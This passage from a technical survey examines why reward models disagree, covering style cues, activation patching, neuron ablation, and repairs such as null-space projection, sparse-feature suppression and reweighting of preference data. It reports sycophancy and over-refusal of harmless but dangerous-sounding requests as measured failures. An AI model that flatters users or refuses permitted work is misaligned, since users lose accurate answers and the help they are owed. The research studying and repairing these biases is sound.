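A large coefficient can also contribute little to a model's average margin. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 94.2% of the chosen responses and 89.5% of the rejected ones as harmless, so harmlessness adds only about 0.10 points to the later model's average margin (2.09 × 0.047). Helpfulness has half the coefficient but adds nearly as much, 0.09 points, because the chosen and rejected responses differ in it more often.

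The later model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier one. It preferred the rejected response on the other 26%, almost a third of which the earlier model had ranked correctly. In many of the remaining pairs, the raters may have been wrong rather than the model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that both models got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right.

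Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of wording more directly by having a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The later model's agreement with people fell by three points. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. This test comes closer to causal evidence than the regression does, though a rewording can change several features at once.

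The style labels are the weakest part of the method. When two smaller language models relabelled a sample, their labels for harmlessness and coherence largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but their labels for sentiment and eloquence were sometimes uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. An unreliable label usually makes a feature's coefficient too small and shifts part of its effect onto correlated features. In a comparison of two reward models, this could hide the stylistic cues the engineer is looking for.

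### Formatting in a French chatbot arena

Preference data often contain formatting cues that are hard to separate. Compar:IA is a French government website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 of these votes with a Bradley–Terry model that accounts for each chatbot's overall strength. The table gives the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each cue.

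| Cue | Fitted alone | Fitted with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Headers and lists each lose about 60% of their apparent effect when the model includes the other cues. Length also overlaps with formatting. Among the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, the estimated effect of bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% once the model included length and measures of language such as vocabulary variety, and the effect of lists was no longer significant. An engineer who tested lists alone would have overestimated their effect several times over.

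Votes like these don't fully determine the weight of each cue, so one training run might reward bold text and another might reward headers. As with unstable SAE features, adding up the contributions of all the formatting cues is safer than attributing the gap to one of them. An engineer who needs a figure for a single cue can fit it alone and with the others to see how much the figure changes.

A cue's effect also depends on context. In the full model, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when people voted after one question and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

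We also can't tell from the votes whether formatting is a spurious cue. Bold text may sway people, or better chatbots may structure their answers more clearly. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the chatbots' ranking for formatting, its correlation with each of seven independent tests of ability fell slightly, though every change was within the margin of error. They conclude that separating the two explanations would require varying the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

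### Swapping activations

Activation patching tests whether an activation inside a network affects the output by replacing it and checking whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and three runs of a language model. The first run records the activations for the Eiffel Tower prompt. The second uses the Colosseum prompt, which the model normally completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one word with the recorded one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change it. Researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and prompts.

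Patching runs a reward model on both responses in a preference pair, copies activations from one run into the other, and measures the change in score. Copying a component's activations from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one tests whether the component is necessary for the preference, and copying them the other way tests whether it is sufficient. Ablation is a cruder alternative that sets the component's activations to zero or to their average value.

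Patching can also work between two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives a base model and a specialised version of it the same input, copies activations from the specialised model into the base model, and measures how much of the gap between their outputs this closes. For two reward models with a common base, an engineer could copy one layer's activations from A into B and check whether B's margin moves towards A's. Copying activations directly between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model would be meaningless because the axes of their activation spaces don't correspond.

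### reward-lens: contributions and causes

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf compared patching with a direct decomposition of the score. The subjects were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The blocks add their outputs to a running total that becomes the final activation h, so the score splits into one contribution per block:

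r = w·(embedding) + Σ w·(attention output) + Σ w·(MLP output) + b

The embedding is the network's initial representation of the last token. Nadaf computed these contributions for about 695 RewardBench pairs per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. ArmoRM has no single w, so Nadaf averaged the weight vectors of its 19 objectives, which makes the figures for ArmoRM approximate.

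The largest contributions came from the end of the network. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness, in both models. In Skywork, the difference between the two responses' running totals, measured along w, typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it typically reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the category, and this point varied much more from pair to pair.

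Nadaf then patched all 64 blocks, one at a time, and ranked them by how much each patch changed the score. The rankings by contribution and by patching effect had these Spearman correlations:

| Category (one pair each) | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.3 and 11.5 points) and the first attention block (6.1). On the correctness pair, three attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects, between 13 and 16 points. Nadaf attributes the weak effect of patching late MLPs to redundancy, since other blocks can compensate for a late MLP, while everything downstream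 depends on the early layers.

The patching method may explain part of this pattern. The two responses usually differ in length, so Nadaf's software copies activations position by position up to the end of the shorter one. The score depends on the last token. If the patched response is the longer one, its last token isn't patched, so patching the last MLP can't change the score. The early effects are also suspiciously large. Replacing the whole preferred response with the rejected one would change the score by exactly the margin between them, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness in Skywork. An effect of 30 points suggests that the patch produced a mixture of the two texts that scored far below either.

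Nadaf acknowledges that patching only one pair per category tests specific examples, not the population. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a block's contribution as its causal effect. Patching all 64 blocks takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with ten seconds to compute the contributions. But if the two rankings really are unrelated, patching only the largest contributors to save time would miss the blocks that have the largest causal effects.

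### How Skywork and ArmoRM respond to cues

Nadaf also used edited pairs to compare the two models' responses to five cues. The comparison uses Cohen's d, which is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A positive value means that the model rewards the cue.

| Cue | Skywork | ArmoRM | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confident tone | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
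| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |
| Repetition | undefined | undefined | 1 |

Confidence and formatting are the best candidates for explaining disagreements between these two models, because one model rewards each of them and the other penalises it. Both models penalise sycophancy, so a disagreement over a flattering answer would have to come from a difference in the size of the penalty.

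The sizes in the table mean very little because, with two pairs, d mostly reflects how similar the two changes are. Changes of −1.0 and −1.4 give a d of about −4.2, while changes of −0.2 and −2.2, which have the same average, give −0.85. So the values for sycophancy, −11.92 for ArmoRM and −5.82 for Skywork, don't show that ArmoRM penalizes it more. The value for repetition is undefined because a single pair has no spread. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per cue.

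### Conflict between two legitimate objectives

Some reward models disagree because they balance things people want differently, with no spurious cue involved. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. For each combination of six small base models (the largest with 1.7 billion parameters) and three random seeds, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs and one on both.

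In each model, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons (individual units inside the MLPs) that were most active on that model's own kind of data, and set them to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered average accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other.

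General damage to the models could produce a similar pattern. Before the ablation, the harmlessness models correctly favoured refusal on 98.7% of the prompts that called for one, but correctly favoured an answer on only 5.8% of the prompts that merely sounded dangerous. After the ablation, these figures were 71% and 33%, both closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the other figures also moved towards 50%. The ablation also pushed scores towards zero, as damage would. Ablating random neurons had less effect, but random neurons are less active, so zeroing them is a smaller change.

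The evidence from shared neurons is better. The neuron sets from the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the models trained on both objectives, ablating the shared neurons lowered performance by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons unique to one objective lowered it by about one point or less.

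Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They scored a task +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons, so the same neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were close, at −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones.

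The overlap between the two sets of neurons also makes interventions riskier. Changing a neuron to reduce excessive refusals could weaken the refusals people want.

### What would count as proof

An engineer who claims that a cue causes a disagreement should be able to show that changing the internal feature for that cue shrinks the disagreement. It should shrink on held-out pairs that weren't used to choose the feature, and it should shrink more than it does when the engineer changes random or matched features.

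To test a length feature, the engineer could set it to the same activation in both responses, run the remaining layers of both models and measure G again. Suppose the average size of G on 200 held-out disagreements falls from 1.6 to 0.7. If changing random features only lowers it to 1.5 and changing matched features only lowers it to 1.4, length has an effect well beyond the disruption caused by changing any feature. If changing matched features also lowers it to 0.8, the experiment provides almost no evidence about length.

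A control is fair when it is matched to the features under test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses control sets with the same number of features in the same layers, so that only the concept differs. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds its control by adding random features until removing them would change the activation by about as much as removing the features under test. This second kind of control would have helped Tanwar and Atanasova separate the role of their neurons from the size of the change.

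*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much these precautions matter. Huang chose the five attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) in the language model GPT-2 that mattered most for copying a word sequence in 100 examples, then ablated them on 100 new ones. The log-probability of the right word fell by 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random sets of heads and 0.05 for sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect.

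But ablating the five heads also hurt GPT-2's predictions on arithmetic. The evidence that they mattered more for copying was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The equivalent check for reward models is to apply the same change to pairs on which the models already agree. If the models' margins shrink on those pairs too, the intervention may only be compressing all the scores. As with edited pairs, measuring margins is better than counting reversed preferences.

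Huang found a more basic problem in some existing code. The code zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together, so it didn't remove any single head. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

Patching can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which one part of a patched direction tracked the concept but didn't affect the output, while another part could affect the output but was normally inactive. Suppose the activation is h = (u, v), where u tracks length and v is zero for all ordinary text, and the score head is (0, 1). The score equals v, so it doesn't depend on length. Two responses that differ by 2 in u have an activation difference of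 (2, 0). Patching only the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal adds (1, 1), which raises v and increases the score by one point. This makes length seem to affect the score, even though making the text longer would not change it.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two features both encode length, removing either one may change little, so each will look unimportant. Adding a feature where it is absent can therefore give a different answer from removing it where it is present. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 features of language models in both ways. Removal supported the claimed role of 183 features, and addition supported 162 of those and 100 others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies both tests to the text itself. It proposes properties of the text that might explain a reward model's scores and keeps those that raise the score when added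 and lower it when removed.

Removing a feature from the final activation changes the score by exactly the feature's calculated contribution, so the experiment can't fail, and it doesn't show that the feature represents length. In a better test, the engineer lengthens a response without adding content and records how much G changes, then repeats the run while holding the length feature at its original value. If most of the change in G disappears, and holding matched features fixed has no such effect, length affects the disagreement mainly through that feature.

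## Repairing a cue in the model or in its training data

After a causal test links a disagreement to a cue, an engineer can either edit the trained reward model or change the data and retrain it. Editing is quick and may need only a few hundred examples. Retraining takes far more time and compute, but it can remove whatever led the model to use the cue.

Either kind of repair should cover both models in the comparison. A cue's part in a disagreement depends on the difference between its weights in the two models, so setting only one of two equal weights to zero creates a disagreement. If the weights are 0.6 and −0.2, setting the first to zero reduces the difference from 0.8 to 0.2, which leaves a quarter of the cue's contribution.

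### Projecting out a direction

Null-space projection removes the part of the final activation h that lies along a probe direction p of length 1:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The strength α is 1 for complete removal and 0.5 for half. Above 1, it reverses the cue. Because the score head is linear, changing its weights has the same effect:

w·h′ = w′·h, with w′ = w − α(w·p)p

An engineer can make the repair once, in the score head, and the model runs as fast as before. To remove several directions, the engineer first makes them perpendicular to one another to avoid subtracting any part twice.

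Suppose h = (quality, length) and w = (1, 0.5). Response A has activation (2, 1), and response B, which is worse but longer, has (1, 4).

| Probe p | α | Repaired head w′ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0.25) | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | −0.8 |

All three repairs make the model prefer A. But in the last row, the engineer fitted the probe to long examples that were also better, so the probe points partly towards quality. Projecting it out cuts the weight on quality by more than half and turns the reward for length into a penalty. A response that is one point better and two units longer now loses by 0.2. A test with only padded bad answers would not reveal this problem.

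At α = 1, the repaired model gives exactly the same average score to the two groups of examples used to compute a difference-of-means probe, whatever the probe represents, so only results on other examples are informative.

*HARVE* estimates the direction by averaging the shift in activation from the right response to the wrong one, over pairs where the reward model preferred the wrong response. This direction points towards higher scores because the wrong response scored higher in every pair. It also includes anything else that the wrong responses had in common.

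### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied null-space projection to the five reward models they had tested for bias. The table shows how much accuracy on mathematics problems changed when the correct solution was verbose instead of concise, and how much accuracy the models lost when a correct answer was hedged. Ideally, the length columns would be zero.

| Reward model | Effect of verbosity (points) | After repair | Loss from hedging (points) | After repair |
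|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The effect of verbosity differed by as much as 59 points between models before the repair and by about 7 afterwards. The models became much more alike in how they treated length, but Fein and colleagues did not measure whether they also agreed more often on which response was best.

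Repairing a cue can't give a model an ability it lacks. Once DeBERTa could no longer rely on length, its accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 84% to 47%, slightly below chance.

The length probe was built from mathematics problems, so RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, tested the repair on unfamiliar text. The repair reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.611 to 0.067, but raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model, which had penalised padding. Mean accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the largest losses in DeBERTa (2.2 points) and the AllenAI model (1.9). Fein and colleagues show statistically that the average loss is under 5 points, but that limit is generous because it is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

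Removing the hedging direction left mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. It also made the preference for direct wording depend on whether the model could answer the question. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred direct wording about 99% of the time, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the repair, it preferred direct wording 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 34% when it did not.

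Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-64 selection, using their length probe for general requests. Among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected responses rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

The paper compares projection with locally weighted regression, an existing correction that estimates how scores vary with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On general requests, the regression cut the correlation between score and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts stayed at about 0.12. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so a correction that works well on pooled data may not improve its selections at all.

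### Cues that are sometimes right

Removing a cue entirely is a mistake when it carries useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. The table gives the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it ranked the right answer first, so higher values mean better calibration.

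| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the calibration of the larger Qwen-based model and cut that of both Llama-based models by more than half. In the Llama-based models, confidence already tracked correctness fairly well, and the projection removed that link along with the bias. An engineer has to choose α separately for each model, on examples not used to fit the probe.

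Agreement with the user was even harder to repair. On mathematics questions, projection raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, projection reduced the larger Qwen-based model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%, but also reduced its acceptance of right ones from 57% to 17%.

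A reward model should raise a response's score for agreeing with the user only when the user is right. The activations barely distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong, so changing the weight of one general agreement direction can't achieve this.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives engineers more control over some forms of sycophancy by combining scores on separate rubric items, each with its own coefficient. A Gemma model labeled the preference data by following the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive. Increasing the penalty on that item substantially narrowed the gap between the ratings a piece of work received when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. This result concerns sensitivity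 to a user's taste, which differs from deference to a factual error. The method also requires a new reward model.

### Suppressing style features

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, measures reliance on style. For each prompt, it has right and wrong responses written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The right response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in Normal comparisons, and the plainer style in Hard comparisons. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three. A good repair should therefore raise Hard accuracy without changing Normal accuracy, and it may well lower Easy accuracy.

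*SteerRM* presents a repair that uses existing sparse autoencoders and needs no training. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes 500 answers in Markdown, plus a copy of each with the same words and no markup.
2. The reward model reads both versions, and SAEs trained on its base model convert the activations into features.
3. Each feature gets a score that is high if the feature fires more on the Markdown version and does so consistently. The method keeps the ten highest-scoring features.
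4. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets those features to zero and replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

The researchers used only the first ten layers, because the SAEs reconstructed later ones badly. Most of the format features were in layers 1 to 3.

Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Hard rose by 7.3 points on average, with gains from 3.4 to 10.3. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore shrank from about 42 points to 29.5. One likely reason most of the gap remained is that the elaborate responses are also longer, and the method targets only markup.

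Some of the change may come from the SAE reconstruction. Passing an activation through one of these SAEs without removing anything shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer. The main comparison is with the unmodified reward model, so it includes this shift. Zeroing ten random features instead would show how much this matters. The result also depends on the sample of pairs. For one Skywork model, the gain on Hard was 9.2 points with 500 pairs and 1.4 with 100.

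The researchers also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. That conclusion is too broad, because Fein and colleagues successfully used null-space projection for length and hedging without an SAE. Null-space projection subtracts an amount that depends on the response, whereas the simpler method subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting to remove.

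The SAE method also worked beyond its original setting. It raised Hard accuracy by 5.7 points on a two-billion-parameter Gemma-based reward model. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers in mathematics and coding lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Setting neurons to their median

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead of learned features. Their method, CIRM, covers five cues: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, it finds the neurons whose activations have the most positive and most negative rank correlations with the cue over 500 benchmark examples. It then fixes those neurons at their median values whenever the model scores a response.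 If m stands for the selected neurons and m* for their medians, the margin between responses x₁ and x₂ becomes

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

The selected neurons can no longer contribute to a difference between the responses. But this step may also remove useful information, because a correlation doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds to length from one that responds to thoroughness.

CIRM fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model based on Gemma, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX, which is based on Llama 3. Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with two corrections for length: a constant penalty per character and the locally weighted regression that Fein and colleagues also tested. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench.

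| Reward model | Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM | Weighted regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

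Accuracy on Easy hardly falls with CIRM. Because style inflates Easy accuracy on this benchmark, this mostly means that the repair did little, although Shinoda and colleagues count it in CIRM's favour. Weighted regression brought the three results for GRM close to equal and lowered accuracy on Normal by about one point. It overcorrected FsfairX, which then favoured the plainer response.

The case for CIRM is stronger in policy training. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on the resulting pairs. When GRM chose the pairs for a Llama 3 policy, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 47.5% without a repair, 50.1% with CIRM and 40.2% with the length penalty. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 41.9% with CIRM and 44.5% with the penalty. Which repair is better depends on whether the judge,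 a language model, had good reason to prefer the longer answers.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

The repairs so far require the engineer to name the cue. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits for seven cues in advance and uses the new data to choose which edits to apply. The cues are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

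They first train an SAE-style network on about 54,000 preference pairs and tie one of its features to each cue, using measurements of the text and, for most cues, controlled rewrites. Then they compute c, the direction in which the final activation varies with that feature across ordinary responses, and edit the score head:

w′ = w − λ (w·c / c·c) c

This is null-space projection with c in place of the probe and λ in place of α. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new set of responses, BiasReducer ranks the cues twice, by how strongly the scores vary with each cue and by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. It then applies up to four edits, without using preference labels for the new responses.

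Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for superficial biases. The better of two methods that used further training raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

The largest of these gains is also the hardest to interpret. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response to one at least 1.3 times as long, so a rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. An edit that turned a reward for length into a penalty would also score very well. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against such an edit, but a matching test in which people preferred the longer response would be more convincing.

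When Liu and colleagues used the SAE's own decoder directions instead of c, single edits gained at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points with c. A direction based on covariance includes everything that varies with the cue in ordinary text. That may be why it changes the scores more, but it also makes it easier to remove some quality by accident.

Policy training suggests that the edits removed little of what the reward model needs to judge quality. With the original Mistral-based reward model, a Qwen policy's responses grew from an average of 274 words to 331. With the edited one, they averaged 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). A Llama policy had nearly the same quality under both reward models, but its sycophancy rating was 0.03 with the edited model and 0.11 with the original.

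### Reweighting the preference data

Editing a reward model doesn't change its training data, so the next model trained on that data may learn the same cue. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimate how each preference pair affects the model's losses on a benchmark, then reweight the pairs and retrain. They applied this method, which they call patterning, to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on about 75,000 pairs.

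They begin by sampling many settings of the network's weights close to the trained ones that still fit the training data. For each setting, they record the loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training pair is

χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

If the settings that fit a pair unusually well also do well on Hard, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues then choose a target t for the change in the losses, here +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, and compute a weight for every pair:

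ρ = 1 + α X⁺t

X is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each benchmark loss and a column for each pair. Its pseudo-inverse X⁺ gives the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce the target, assuming effects add linearly. About 5% of the weights came out negative, so Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and used the weights' absolute values.

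Over five seeds, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell by 14.0 points on Easy, 1.5 on Normal and 1.4 on RewardBench 2. The changes varied widely by subject. In chat, Easy and Hard started 61 points apart and both ended at about 66%. In coding, neither changed, and a gap of 44 points remained.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. The weights do more than crudely correct for length. Their correlation with the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses was only −0.23, and reweighting by length alone overshot the target and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 more.

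The main side effect was a 44-point drop in accuracy on Easy for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, which removed much of the evidence against needless refusals. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on Hard remained.

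A finer target, with separate losses for five kinds of prompt, avoided most of this damage. Scores rose 10.2 points on Hard but fell 5.6 on Easy and 4.3 on RewardBench 2, and the method reversed the labels of 18% of the pairs.

Patterning also made training results less consistent. Across the five seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.3 to 3.0 points on Easy and from 1.2 to 2.5 on Hard. The original models all relied on style to a similar degree. The repaired models relied on it less, but to more varied degrees, so the repair could increase disagreement between seeds even as it improved the average model.

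Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, before any retraining. *DynaCF* (2026) describes another way to reweight pairs. It edits responses by fixed rules and bases each pair's weight on how sensitive the reward model is to the edits.

### Is the bias in the data or in the model?

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without estimating any new susceptibilities. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

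| Base model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about equally well at all three Gemma sizes, so largely the same preference pairs must push each of these models towards style. This suggests the data is a source of the bias. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, the bias looks more like a structural failure than underspecification, and the small differences between seeds before the repair also support this reading.

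The Llama result complicates this explanation. Before the repair, the Llama-based model relied on style almost as much as Gemma 2 9B did. The gap between Easy and Hard was 40 points for Llama and 45 for Gemma. If the data alone determined which pairs teach the cue, the same weights should have helped both models. Llama may learn its reliance on style from different pairs, or more of that reliance may come from pretraining. Estimating weights on Llama and using them to train both models would help distinguish these possibilities.

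*SteerRM* found ten format features in a Skywork model and suppressed them in five other reward models with the same base architecture. Accuracy on Hard rose in all five, by 1.3 to 28.4 points. Two of the five are descended from Skywork reward models, but the other three are not, so fine-tuning seems to leave the base model's representation of Markdown largely intact.

Reward models vary more in how much they rely on those features. In the Tulu reward model, suppressing the Skywork features lowered accuracy by 37.7 points on Easy and 10.4 on Normal, whereas suppressing features chosen for Tulu itself lowered it by 5.5 and 0.2 points. Two reward models can therefore inherit the same feature and then learn to use it differently. Engineers can reuse a list of candidate features across models with the same base, but for each model they should choose which features to suppress and how strongly.

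### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on how the cue relates to quality and on how much of the model and its training data an engineer can change.

| Cue | What the engineer can use | Repair to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length or another countable property | Scores only | A penalty fitted among responses to the same prompt | Rewarding short answers |
| Length or hedging | Final activations and score head | Null-space projection | A probe that partly represents quality |
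| Markdown or stock polite phrases | All activations and an SAE for the base model | Suppressing a few early features | Removing signals of clear structure |
| Several known cues, in varying mixtures | Score head, activations and preference pairs | Edits selected for each dataset, as in BiasReducer | Overcorrection that one-sided tests miss |
| A cue that every training run learns | Preference data and the means to retrain | Reweighting the pairs | Losing good lessons from the same pairs |
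| Agreement with factual errors | Preference data and the means to retrain | Pairs in which the user is wrong, balanced by pairs in which the user is right | Losing useful agreement |

A team that can read the final activations can try projection in an afternoon. If no value of α reduces the cue's harm on held-out pairs without also lowering accuracy where the cue is helpful, the useful and harmful parts of the cue probably share a direction, and it is then better to change the training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise recommends auditing and reweighting preference data to reduce sycophancy.

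Retraining methods need realistic examples of the problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests its method by adding "Yes, you are right." to some of the training responses, for example 40% of them. A fixed phrase is much easier to detect than deference to a plausible mistake, so success with the phrase is weak evidence of success with deference. Sycophancy pairs should include users who make varied, believable mistakes, and the same questions with users who are right.

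None of these methods can settle a difference in values, such as whether to favor freedom over love. Projecting out the direction for this preference would set its weight to zero, which is also a choice about values.

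## Checking that a repair worked

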